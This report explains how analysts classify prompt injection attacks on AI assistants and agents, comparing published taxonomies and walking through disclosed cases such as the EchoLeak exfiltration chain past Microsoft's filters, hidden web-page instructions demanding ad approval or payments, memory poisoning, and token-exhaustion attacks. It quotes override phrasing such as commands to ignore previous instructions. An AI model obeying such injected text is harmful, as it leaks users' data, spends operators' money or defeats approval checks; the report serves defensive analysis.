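# Classifying attacker motives and tactics in prompt injection attacks

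## What is a prompt injection, and which parts of one can an analyst see?

A prompt injection is text written by an attacker that an AI system follows as an instruction, against the instructions of its operator or user. These systems run on large language models, programs that take in text and continue it, and companies use them to answer customers, sort email, review code and browse the web. The term dates from 2022. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications, as it had in every earlier edition. Recorded incidents remain relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

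An analyst investigating a prompt injection attack can read what the attacker told the system to do and how the attacker phrased it, and can often see what the system did next. The injected text only partly reveals the attacker's purpose, so the analyst has to infer it and can be wrong.

### Why a model mistakes data for instructions

Ordinary software can keep commands separate from the data they work on. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses databases as an example. A programmer can use a parameterised query to guarantee that the database engine never runs a customer's name as a command, whatever characters the name contains.

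A language model offers no such guarantee. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic study of how attackers build their injections, write the input to a model as a context

C = ⟨s, u, d⟩

where s is the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), u is the user's message and d is everything the system fetches along the way: documents, web pages, emails, the output of tools. The model ought to obey s and u and treat d purely as material. But all three reach it as one continuous run of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and all the model does with them is predict the next token. Nothing in that operation separates an order from the operator from an order in an email.

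Developers try to restore the distinction between sources of text with role tags, which label each stretch as system, user or tool output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell tested these tags in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to recognise which tag surrounds a piece of text. They then put real user messages inside tool-output tags. If the tags determined how a model represents text, the probes should no longer have classified these messages as user text, but in four models they still gave them, on average, a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being user text. A model can therefore give a command on a web page the user's authority simply because it sounds like something a user would write.

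The weakness may be permanent in current model designs. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that no defence can be perfect while instructions and data share one representation and nothing enforces a separation between them. The proof does not cover designs that separate the two, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists some candidates, including data blocks that the model cannot execute and external policy engines that decide which text may authorise an action. The survey describes delimiters and written warnings as useful engineering but not a hard boundary.

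### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct injection, the attacker types to the system. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves text in a web page, email, file or tool output that the system will read. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Damianakis and Psounis, summarising several vendors' documents, give an end user's message medium authority and a retrieved document none, so only a direct attacker has any authority to exceed.

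People often use "prompt injection" for jailbreaks as well, though Willison (2024) argues that they are different. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to produce what its safety training makes it refuse. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target, but define prompt injection by its mechanism, in which attacker text overrides the instructions of an application or a user. Text that makes a support bot recommend a competitor is only an injection, since it breaks only the operator's rules. A forbidden question put to a model with no operator instructions to override is only a jailbreak. An attack can also be both, as when someone plants a forbidden request in a document that a user wants summarised. Unlike "prompt injection", the word "jailbreak" therefore implies something about what the attacker wanted.

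Whether a sentence is an injection depends on what the user asked for as well as on its wording. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) imagine a document containing an instruction to send the completed report to a given address. The instruction is a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, but if the user asked for a summary, it is content to report and the assistant should not act on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) raises a related difficulty for the popular definition under which a system should ignore every instruction in text tagged as data. A finer policy has to find the instructions in the data and then decide which to follow.

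### One message, taken apart

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant that can search a mailbox and send messages. This assistant is an agent, an AI system that acts through tools. An employee asks it to summarise a message from a supplier. The message contains delivery dates, prices, and an instruction for the assistant to forward the whole thread to an address outside the company. Schneier (2024) used an early version of this case in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* to illustrate the old security problem of mixing data with commands.

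The attack has six layers.

| Layer | Meaning | In the supplier's message | How an analyst knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The behaviour the text literally asks for | Forward the thread to an outside address | Reads it |
| Construction | The way the text tries to gain compliance | A bare order, with no disguise and no reason | Reads it |
| Delivery | The channel, the placement, and whether people can see the text | The body of an email, in plain view | Finds it in the original message |
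| Objective | The result the attacker seeks in or through the system | Perhaps to obtain the prices in the thread | Infers it |
| Motive | Why the attacker wants that result | Perhaps money | Infers it |
| Impact | The harm that follows if the attack succeeds, whatever the attacker intended | An outsider reads a confidential thread | Works it out from what the system can reach |

Construction and delivery make up an attack's method, the part an analyst can observe apart from the request. A technique is a named form of construction or delivery, such as a fake system notice or white text on a white page. In the frameworks of MITRE, a US research organisation, a "tactic" is the goal of an attack step, but HiddenLayer, an AI security company, uses the word for a family of prompt techniques that exploit the same mechanism.

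General security practice separates an attacker's objective from their motive, though the two are easy to confuse. Documentation on MetaCPAN lists separate fields in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information, for an attacker's goals (what they are trying to do) and primary motivation (why they are doing it). Intel (2015) likewise treats motive as a property of the attacker. A criminal who works for profit takes what converts easily to cash, while someone who wants notoriety ignores assets that would bring no attention. Two people might share the objective of reading the prices in the supplier's thread but have different motives, one to undercut a bid and the other to embarrass the company in the press.

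### Changing one layer at a time

These layers have separate names because an attacker can change any one of them and leave the others alone. Damianakis and Psounis demonstrate this for construction. They take one request, that an email assistant send meeting notes to an outside address, and write it several ways: as a bare order; after a command to ignore all previous instructions; behind the label "System:", as if from the operator; with a claim to be the system administrator; and in Base64, an encoding that looks like gibberish to a person. The line in the supplier's message could take any of these forms, and the thread would still go to the same address.

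How an injection is constructed affects whether it works. Ye and colleagues put the same command, to leak a file, into 212 different framings, placed them in web pages and sampled 1,000 attempts against an agent. The attack succeeded in 2 per cent of attempts in the group where the probes registered the command least strongly as user text, and in 70 per cent in the group where they registered it most strongly.

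Delivery varies just as much. Chang and colleagues put the same instruction in the visible body of a web page and then in an HTML comment, which the agent receives but the browser does not display. Damianakis and Psounis examine thirteen disclosed incidents, including a 2025 attack on Perplexity's Comet browser that hid a plainly worded instruction behind a spoiler tag on Reddit. A follow-up put the instruction in an image as faint text. Invisible characters are harder to classify because they hide text from people, as a delivery method might, but also change what reaches the model. Damianakis and Psounis count them as construction.

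An attacker can also keep the method and change the request. Chang and colleagues use an invoice as the carrier for four different requests: send a copy to an outsider, pay the invoice, report a total of $50 when the invoice shows $500, and save a standing rule that sends out every future invoice.

Objective and motive can differ even when the text is identical. The line in the supplier's message could come from a fraudster who wants the bank details in the thread, a competitor who wants the prices, or a security researcher who only wants to learn whether the assistant follows it and will delete whatever arrives.

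An attack's impact is also independent of the attacker's motive. A researcher's test, meant to be harmless, causes a serious leak if the thread contains news of an unannounced merger, while a fraudster who obtains a thread of pleasantries does the company little harm. If the assistant has no tool for sending mail, it can't forward the thread, whoever wrote the instruction. Chang and colleagues label an attack by its intended effect and keep the observed outcome separate, since the same attack may succeed on one run and fail on the next.

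### What an analyst can see

An analyst can inspect the injected text, its placement, the system's behaviour and the logs, provided somebody kept them. David C advises operators to log enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output, its tool use and its calls to other software. Failed calls are also worth monitoring, because an attacker will probably need several tries. In the supplier case, a good log would include the message as the assistant received it, the employee's request for a summary, and a call to the mail tool with an outside address as the recipient. Without that log, the analyst may have only a correct summary. Chang and colleagues, discussing checks on answers, also point out that a correct response does not rule out an unauthorised side effect.

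An analyst needs more than the text to describe even the observable layers. In Chang and colleagues' scheme, the analyst needs to know the user's task to say whether an instruction is off-topic, and the system's policy to say whether the instruction's source counts as trusted. Whether the text was hidden depends on how it was displayed to the user. Whether a person could have understood it depends on the person, since only some reviewers can read a line of French.

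HiddenLayer bases APE, its classification of adversarial prompts, on the division between what analysts observe and what they infer. Lu (2026) writes in *Updating HiddenLayer's APE Taxonomy* that analysts can directly observe prompts and the resulting system behaviour, but can't observe intent unless the attacker discloses it: "Objectives, intents, and goals are not prompt features. They are interpretations of behavior." HiddenLayer's *About the APE Taxonomy* states that the aim is to avoid "brittle one-to-one mappings between method and motive", which are rules that assign each method exactly one objective or motive, such as a rule that every fake system notice means data theft. HiddenLayer's own examples, such as exposing a system prompt or triggering an unauthorised tool call, are objectives rather than motives as this report uses the terms. The warning applies more strongly to motive,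 because inferring a motive from the text takes one more step than inferring an objective.

The request is harder to place. An analyst can read it, so it belongs with the observations, and it is often a strong clue to the objective: an order to forward a thread to a particular outside address makes it likely that somebody wants the thread. Damianakis and Psounis go further and let the request fix the objective. In their formal definition the attacker looks for the injected text x that maximises

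Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True],

the probability that a judge finds the model's response R to satisfy the attacker's objective O, and the request determines O. That is reasonable for a benchmark, where the experimenters wrote the attacks and know what counts as success. An analyst holding a message from a stranger has x, perhaps has R, and has to guess at O.

Disclosed attacks show that a request can reveal little about the attacker's objective. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on the coding agent Devin in which a web page had the agent start a local web server over its files and visit a second page. Only the second page told it to open that server to the public internet and leak the address. An analyst who had only the first page would see an instruction to run a local server, which developers do routinely. In an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a document made the assistant complete the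 user's summary and then ask whether the information had been helpful. Answering either yes or no caused the assistant to store a malicious instruction in its memory.

In a 2025 attack on GitHub Copilot, another incident in Damianakis and Psounis, the injected text made the agent turn on a setting that approves its actions automatically. With the setting on, the attacker could run code on the victim's machine, but an analyst can't tell from the request to change the setting what that code would be for. Rehberger, a security researcher, wrote the text and publicly disclosed the flaw, and a criminal could have used the same text.

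## What do attackers try to achieve?

An analyst who has to infer an attacker's objective can draw on the list of candidates Lu published for HiddenLayer in June 2026, which is arranged under the three properties that security teams traditionally protect. Confidentiality means information reaches only the people entitled to it. Integrity means a system does the work its users and operator intend, and its records stay accurate. Availability means people can use the system when they need it, at an acceptable speed and a cost its operator can afford.

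| Property under attack | Objectives on the list |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Expose the system prompt; expose internal policies or tool specifications; take a user's data; leak data from one user or customer organisation to another; leak documents from the store a system searches; leak secrets such as access keys; extract training data; extract the model; expose protected content |
| Integrity | Redirect the task; manipulate a workflow; cause false statements; steer recommendations; use a tool without authorisation; change stored data or settings without authorisation; deliver an exploit to another system; induce bias; obtain content that policy forbids |
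| Availability | Deny service; add latency; inflate the bill; exhaust the context window, tokens or agent loops |

One attack can fit two entries. The order to forward the supplier's thread both takes a user's data and uses the mail tool without authorisation. One way to choose is to ask which result would satisfy the attacker on its own. Forwarding an email without the thread would gain the attacker nothing, so the data is the objective and the mail tool is the means. An earlier version of the list counted evading filters as an objective, but Lu reasons similarly that attackers usually evade a filter to reach some other goal.

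The list doesn't include frequencies, but Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has published some for injections on public web pages. The most common intent in its telemetry was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output, at 28.6 per cent, followed by destroying data, at 14.2 per cent. Theft of sensitive information was too small a category to be shown separately. These figures depend on how Unit 42 interpreted each text, and they probably understate theft, because an attacker who wants one company's files has little reason to put the instruction on a public page when an email would reach the company directly.

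### Data theft

To steal data through an indirect injection, an attacker needs a system that has access to private data, reads text the attacker controls, and can send data out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The attacker can't instruct a system that never reads outside text, and if the system can't send data out, the data gets no further than the victim's own screen. Damianakis and Psounis report a working assumption among practitioners that the model's own behaviour can't make an agent safe once it combines all three.

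A direct attacker doesn't need a separate way to get stolen information out, because the system replies to the person who typed the injection. Someone who gets a support bot to recite its system prompt can read it in the reply. Unit 42 points out that attackers can use a leaked system prompt to design better jailbreaks, so this theft may be a step towards another goal.

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711), combined all three conditions. Copilot answers an employee's questions by retrieving relevant emails and files from everything the employee can open. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker outside the company who can't query Copilot but can send the employee an email. Once Copilot retrieves that email to answer a question, private data and untrusted text are in the same context. The outward channel was harder to find because Copilot could not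 send email on its own and Microsoft had added several safeguards.

The attack got past them in four steps:

1. Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier that looked for instructions aimed at the assistant. The attacker phrased the email as an ordinary business request to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot about a work matter, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Following the email's instructions, it put sensitive details from those documents into a web address inside its answer. A filter removed external links written in the usual format but missed a second format for the same thing.
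3. A link leaks nothing until somebody clicks it, so the attacker had Copilot present the address as the location of an image. The chat window loads images automatically, and the request for the image carried the data in the address.
4. Microsoft allowed images to load only from approved domains. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams preview service that would fetch other addresses on request, and it passed the data on to the attacker's server.

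An analyst who looked only at Copilot's tools would have missed this channel, because the data left through the window that displays its answers.

The victim of such a theft sees a plausible answer from Copilot and, at most, what looks like a broken image. The email also tells Copilot not to mention where the instructions came from. The attacker can confirm the theft from their server logs, which record a request containing the stolen data, sent from Microsoft's servers or the victim's own address. A defender would need records of outgoing requests to detect the theft.

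Researchers at Aim Labs built the EchoLeak attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which deployed a fix in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Aim Security rated its severity 9.3 on the standard ten-point scale, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system, but there was no known victim, and "real-world" in their subtitle refers to the product. Willison regards it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Unlike the earlier attacks he describes, EchoLeak did not need anybody to click a link.

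The people who built EchoLeak were doing research, but the same theft could also serve extortion, commercial spying or protest.

The motive is less clear in a case from the open web. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, describes a page whose hidden comment tells AI assistants to send the page's author a secret access key. Sewani classifies this as key theft, but the comment also tells the assistant not to analyse the page's code or reveal "the flag", which in security competitions is the hidden string that players have to find. The page's author may therefore have been running a puzzle and trying to stop players from using AI to solve it, in which case the demand for a key could be a joke.

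### Task redirection

In task redirection, the system delivers a result the attacker chose instead of the one its user or operator wanted. The attacker doesn't need private data or a way to send data out, because the system gives the result to someone who will act on it. The system must have some influence over a decision, such as which advert to approve or which supplier to recommend.

Unit 42 reported an attempt of this kind in December 2025, the first it knew of against an AI system that reviews adverts. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Using text hidden from human visitors, the page's author told the AI reviewer that a compliance team had already validated the advert and demanded approval. The page contained 24 separate injection attempts, and its code labelled the hiding methods as numbered layers. The author presumably used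 several methods so that if a filter caught one, another would get through.

A successful attack would produce an approval that looks like any other. The platform could discover the attack by having a person or a second system recheck the page, or it might hear from cheated customers. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack getting past a deployed advert checker, so the page is evidence of what its author wanted, but not evidence that the method works.

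The motive here is fairly easy to infer, mostly from the rest of the page, where a button leads to a shop that takes orders for the glasses. In the hidden text, the author requests only approval, which earns nothing by itself. The money would come from people who saw the approved advert and bought the glasses. An analyst with only the hidden text could tell that the author wanted an advert approved, but would have much less evidence that the advert was a scam.

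Companies also use redirection for promotion. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. It found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, meant to plant recommendations in the assistants' memory. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning. It works because many assistants accept links that fill in the user's first message, and some save facts and preferences that they apply in later conversations.

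A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prewritten prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations on related subjects. Microsoft describes a hypothetical finance director who clicks such a button on a blog post, forgets about it, and weeks later asks the same assistant to compare cloud suppliers.

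This delivery method falls between direct and indirect injection. The company wrote the instruction, as an outside attacker does in an indirect injection, but it reaches the model as part of the user's message and so has the user's authority. A defence that treats only web pages and documents as untrusted would not catch it.

Users can look for evidence in the assistant's list of saved memories, if it has one. A biased answer is weaker evidence, since the assistant might have recommended the company anyway. Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many recommendations changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Every prompt it found contained an instruction to remember something, but that was almost guaranteed because Microsoft had searched for attempts to influence memory.

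The evidence for a commercial motive is better, because Microsoft identified who was behind the prompts. All came from real companies, one of them a security vendor, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them. It also traced the practice to freely available tools that their makers advertise for getting websites cited in AI answers. The harm can go beyond what a company intended. Some of the sites have comment sections, and an assistant that has learned to trust the site may also trust instructions a stranger posts there.

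Companies and fraudsters can both try to get AI assistants to recommend them. Unit 42 found a phishing site that impersonates a well-known betting platform, with a line in its footer telling AI systems to recommend it as the only trusted source. A company promoting its software may word its request in much the same way, so the analyst has to examine the site to tell the two apart.

An attacker can profit directly by redirecting an agent that can spend money. Unit 42 and Sewani both describe a page with a hidden comment that tells an agent to send $5,000 through a PayPal link. This could work only on an agent that has access to a payment account and permission to use it without asking its owner. The payment would appear in the account's transactions, so the victim would be more likely to notice it than a biased recommendation.

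### Resource exhaustion

An attacker who exhausts a system's resources makes the victim lose money, time or the use of the system, but takes no data and gains no influence over a decision. Lu splits this into four objectives. Denial of service stops the system from doing useful work, latency inflation makes people wait, and denial of wallet runs up the bill. The fourth covers exhaustion of the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), of tokens, and of agent loops, in which an agent repeats steps without need. It differs from the others because it is a means to them. An attacker could use up tokens or trap an agent in a loop to stop the agent, slow it down or make it expensive to run.

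These attacks require very little access. The system has to read the attacker's text and be free to spend tokens on it. The cost comes from the way providers charge, which is usually by the token, with separate prices for input and output. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, write the cost of a session of t model calls as

C = Σ (pᵢ × input price + oᵢ × output price), for i = 1 to t,

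where pᵢ and oᵢ are the numbers of input and output tokens in call i. An attacker can therefore raise the cost by lengthening the output, enlarging the input or adding calls.

An injection can raise an operator's bill by making answers longer. Suppose a provider charges $10 per million output tokens, input is free and nothing limits the length of an answer. An ordinary answer of 500 tokens costs 500 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.005. If an injection stretches it to 20,000 tokens, it costs $0.20, or 40 times as much. Few operators would notice one such answer, but if the assistant reads a page containing the injection 10,000 times a day, the daily cost rises from $50 to $2,000.

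An answer of 20,000 visible tokens would be conspicuous. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *OverThink* by targeting reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, often where users can't see it. They planted decoy problems in the pages such a model retrieves, along with instructions to solve the problem and leave it out of the answer. The problems people find hardest were not the best decoys. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku puzzle, close to the 20,000 assumed above, but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The user still gets a correct answer and, on a free or fixed-price plan, pays nothing extra. The company that runs the application pays for the extra tokens.

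Providers usually cap the length of a single response. Unit 42 found a web page with instructions for AI systems to print one word five million times. At one token per word and the price assumed above, that would cost $50, but a cap of 16,384 tokens would reduce the cost to about 16 cents. An attacker can get around the cap by making an agent respond many times. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, did this with a malicious tool server, a program that an agent calls for help with a task. The server withheld the real result and kept returning instructions to call again, each time with a long, pointless list of numbers. After a set number of calls, it returned the correct result and the agent finished its task.

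In *SkillBloat*, Zheng and Chen (2026) attacked coding agents through skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. They had a language model rewrite harmless skills to include extra reports, checks and retries that look like diligent work. On one very simple task, the cost rose from $0.21 to $5.41.

Extra calls also raise the cost of input. Many agents send the whole conversation back to the model at each call, including everything earlier tools returned, so one long tool result appears on the bill again and again. If the first prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T, then N calls use

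N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

input tokens in total, according to Zhang and colleagues. With P and T both at 1,000, ten calls use 55,000 tokens and twenty calls use 210,000, so doubling the calls nearly quadruples the input. Deleting old results would stop this growth, but agents often need them. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with the full history succeeded at least 10 times out of 12, and agents whose history had been deleted succeeded twice.

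The four studies report the following increases.

| Study | Where the attacker's text sits | What the researchers tested | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Retrieved pages and documents | Reasoning models on three sets of questions | Reasoning tokens rose 13, 46 and 12 times |
| Zhou and colleagues | A tool server | Six models on two benchmarks, in a simulated agent | Output tokens rose 66 to 658 times |
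| Zheng and Chen | A skill file | 50 tasks on Claude Code and Codex, with two models each | Total tokens rose 5.4 to 10.1 times on average, and 75.9 times at most |
| Zhang and colleagues | Results returned by a tool | 69 attack sessions and 9 normal ones, at listed prices | Median cost was $0.715 under attack and $0.014 in normal use; the maximums were $3.40 and $0.025 |

These multiples are hard to compare because the studies count different tokens and start from different baselines. The 658-fold increase in Zhou and colleagues' results came from a model that normally used 87 tokens for a query and used 57,255 under attack, the smallest total under attack in the experiment. The model with the lowest multiple, 66, used about 85,000 tokens under attack and would have cost more at the same price per token. Zhang and colleagues also report a multiple of 14,293, but it compares the input of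 a whole session with that of its first call, which began from a trigger of no more than ten tokens. Their dollar figures are more useful for estimating losses.

Zheng and Chen's averages use the best of twenty malicious versions of the skill for each task, so they show what a persistent attacker could achieve. A single attempt would usually achieve less. Zhou and colleagues ran their experiments in a simulator with fixed tool results, and they warn that production systems may behave differently.

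Wasted tokens also take time. While Zhou and colleagues' attack ran, unrelated work on the same hardware slowed to about half its normal speed on average, because the long conversations filled the processors' memory. People who had never used the malicious tool would have waited longer. In some systems the delay could matter far more than the bill. A few seconds of extra computation cost very little, but a moving robot may need its answer sooner. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes attacks on robots that use a vision-language model to interpret what they see, including written text. Text in the scene reliably slowed the model only when it looked as if it called for difficult reasoning.

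The victim's settings can determine which kind of harm occurs. In Zhang and colleagues' account, an agent with a spending limit reaches it and stops before finishing its task, which amounts to a denial of service. The same attack on an agent without a limit produces a growing bill. An analyst who sees only the outcome can't tell whether the attacker wanted the agent to stop or to keep spending.

Attackers can also deny service without using many tokens, by getting the system to refuse. Sewani describes a page with a hidden notice that falsely claims a copyright owner has forbidden AI systems to answer questions about it. Another page imitates an internal control code to try to trigger a standard refusal. If these attacks work, the system may use fewer tokens than normal, so an alarm based on cost would not go off.

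A successful attack on cost or latency is most visible in usage records. The agent's answers may look normal, since an attacker who wants to keep wasting money has reason to let the agent finish its work. In Zheng and Chen's experiments, between 80 and 92 per cent of tasks succeeded under the strongest attacks, compared with 76 to 94 per cent without them. Zhou and colleagues found that safety monitors flagged less than 3 per cent of their attacks, because nothing in the conversation looked harmful. *Clawdrain* (2026), a study of malicious skills for the OpenClaw agent, criticises earlier evaluations for rarely separating an agent's resource use from task completion, the correctness of the answer and what the user could see.

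Money is a less obvious motive here than in theft or fraud, because the money the victim loses goes to the model provider. A competitor might still profit from making a rival's product slow or expensive, and an extortionist could demand payment to stop. Unit 42 regards minor attempts, such as the page with a prompt to repeat one word five million times, as playful, protective or otherwise not malicious. The attacks in the table's four studies were done for research.

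### Mixed objectives and motives

Some attackers pursue several objectives at once. Unit 42 found a page whose hidden text contains a complaint about data scraping (the automated collection of web content), an order for the AI system to delete every file on its machine, and a command that creates processes until the machine crashes. Unit 42 labels this both data destruction and denial of service, which fall under integrity and availability on Lu's list. The complaint suggests that the author wanted to protect the page's content. Unit 42 associates protective motives with its lowest severity level, but rates this page critical because of the damage the commands could do.

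A single page can also target different systems with different objectives. On one personal website, hidden text tells recruiters' software that the candidate is extremely qualified and turns other AI systems away. Unit 42 records both recruitment manipulation and a harmless attempt to prevent scraping, and either label alone would leave out part of the injection.

Sewani found a hidden paragraph in a website's footer that tells AI systems to credit the site's author by name, suggest that readers contact him about consulting or licensing, and insert the word "cows" repeatedly. The request for credit could win him business, and it could also protect his claim to his work. Sewani suggests that the word "cows" may be there to test whether the injection works or to spoil the summary deliberately, but it could equally be a joke.

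Several motives can also lie behind a single objective. The hidden copyright notice is meant to make an AI system offer the user a poem about corn instead of answering questions about a page. Sewani points out that silencing an AI could help someone avoid content moderation, unfavourable reviews or a competitor's research, which could be worth money. Sewani also thinks the poem may be meant to confirm that the injection succeeded, which would suit an author who was only experimenting. A writer might post the same notice to keep AI products from reusing an article, or to protest against the companies that make them.

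## How do existing schemes separate the aim from the method?

Researchers and security bodies have published dozens of schemes for classifying prompt injections. Some sort attacks by the attacker's goal, and others by the access an attack needs, its stage, or the wording of the text, so two analysts who agree on every fact about the supplier's message can still classify it differently.

### The first schemes

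Perez and Ribeiro named attacks by goal in their 2022 paper *Ignore Previous Prompt*. Goal hijacking makes the model print text the attacker chose instead of doing its job, and prompt leaking makes it reveal its own instructions. Neither name indicates how the attacker worded the injection, since a command to ignore earlier instructions can be used for both. Damianakis and Psounis, who have compared 44 published schemes with their own, note that Perez and Ribeiro assembled their attacks from interchangeable blocks. Only the blocks for instructions and for delimiters (characters that separate one part of a prompt from the next) describe how an attack is built.

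A year later Greshake and colleagues, writing about indirect injection, listed threats and injection methods separately. The threats were information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability, with 18 subdivisions. The methods are mostly ways to deliver the injection, such as leaving text where a system will find it, sending it to the system, or tricking a user into entering it. A third list covers the parties an attack affects, from end users to the model itself. This comes closer to a full description of an attack, but the threats include injections that spread like worms from system to system. Spreading is a method, and the attacker presumably uses it to achieve some other aim.

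In 2023, the organisers of HackAPrompt, a worldwide competition, produced a longer list of 29 techniques and a separate list of intents, which already included wasting tokens and denying service. They drew the techniques from earlier papers and from the competition, and some are varieties of others. "Context switching", for instance, covers both extending the model's current task and pretending that the task has ended. Damianakis and Psounis object that the organisers listed what they had found without deriving it from an explanation of why injections work. Readers can't tell from such a list what might be missing.

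### Sorting by goal, access or stage

MITRE's ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems, using the same basic layout as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. A tactic is the goal of one step in an attack, such as exfiltration (getting data out), and a technique is a way of reaching that goal. The August 2026 release lists prompt injection as a technique, with direct, indirect and triggered forms.

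ATLAS has few terms for how an injection is worded. Damianakis and Psounis looked at its techniques for language models, retrieval and agents, and found three that describe how an injection is constructed: delaying an instruction until a later event, planting a false entry in the store a system searches, and obfuscating a prompt. A few more, such as role-play, appear as strategies under the entry for jailbreaks. Other techniques describe what a successful injection does, such as destroying data through an agent's tools or using up an agent's resources. An ATLAS "technique" can therefore be either a way of writing the text or a result of the model obeying it, and one attack can have several of these labels.

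The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks by both objective and required capability in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025). It lists four attacker objectives for generative AI: breaking availability, violating integrity, compromising privacy and enabling misuse. Capabilities include being able to query the system, or controlling a resource it reads, its training data or the model itself. For prompt injection, capability roughly corresponds to how the attacker delivers the prompt. An attacker who can query the system can inject directly, and one who controls a web page or document it reads can inject indirectly.

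NIST's main categories don't cover how an attack is constructed, though some of its finer categories do. One of these, "disruptive output formatting", includes making a model replace letters with lookalikes so that its answer becomes useless. The name combines a method with a purpose, and Damianakis and Psounis classify the category as partly construction and partly goal.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and Nassi, 2026) treats injections as a way of delivering malware in several steps, and divides an attack into seven stages. Initial access is the injection, and privilege escalation covers jailbreaks and other ways of getting the model to do what it would normally refuse. The remaining stages are reconnaissance, persistence, command and control (giving further orders to a compromised system), lateral movement to other systems, and actions on objective, which include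 data theft and running code on the victim's machine.

A scheme of this kind lets an analyst describe a step in an attack without knowing the attacker's objective. For the injection that made GitHub Copilot approve its own actions, an analyst can use the kill chain's label for bypassing an approval and leave the objective blank.

### Recording intent and method side by side

Unit 42 classifies injections on web pages by attacker intent and payload engineering. It divides payload engineering into delivery methods, or how the attacker embeds a prompt in a page, and "jailbreak methods", or how the attacker words it. The second group corresponds to construction, but its name is confusing because an instruction can use one of these methods without asking for anything the model's safety training forbids. Unit 42 found 22 techniques in use across the two groups, and it labels each of its twelve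 example cases by intent, delivery and wording. For example, it labels the fake betting site "SEO poisoning" (manipulating what search engines and AI systems recommend), "visible plaintext" and "social engineering".

Some labels on the intent axis also include a motive. "Benign anti-scraping" combines an objective, keeping AI systems away from a page's content, with a judgement that the author meant no harm. An analyst who is sure of the objective but knows nothing about the author can't use the label without making that judgement. Unit 42 also bases its severity levels on intent, so a wrong guess about the author can make the severity rating wrong too.

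Unit 42's label for one method, "social engineering", is very broad. It covers false claims of authority and prompts that give the model a new persona. It also covers the order to print "cabbage" five million times, which tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and offers no reason, and the hidden comment that tells an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. If a plain order counts as social engineering, readers can learn little from the label about how an attacker tried to persuade the model.

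HiddenLayer's APE taxonomy goes further in separating observation from inference. In *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering*, Parker, Simpson and Lu (2025) started from the "tactics, techniques and procedures" that security analysts use. They replaced procedures with prompts and added a separate layer for objectives, making four layers.

- A prompt is the actual text or sequence of inputs.
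- A technique is a pattern that recurs across prompts. In refusal suppression, for example, the attacker forbids the model to use the words it would normally refuse with.
- A tactic is a group of techniques that exploit the model in a similar way. Faking the output of a tool and faking earlier turns of a conversation are two techniques, and both belong to the tactic "context manipulation".
- An objective is what the attacker appears to want. It has no fixed link to any technique or tactic.

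An analyst labels the first three layers from the text and adds an objective only if the surrounding evidence supports one. Parker and colleagues also allow for harmless prompts that match a technique and malicious prompts that match none. A security trainer's sample attack can therefore have the same technique label as a criminal's real one, and a criminal's direct request may have none.

The observable layers of HiddenLayer's scheme still cover more than wording. Damianakis and Psounis point out that some of its techniques concern delivery, such as getting a planted document to rank higher in a system's search results. They count another technique, stop-token prevention, as partly a goal, since keeping the model from ending its answer may be what the attacker wants.

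### Two meanings of "tactic"

MITRE uses "tactic" for something an attacker wants from a step, such as exfiltration, while HiddenLayer uses it for a group of techniques that deceive the model in similar ways, such as context manipulation. Incident reports that follow different schemes can therefore both have a "tactic" field and be impossible to compare.

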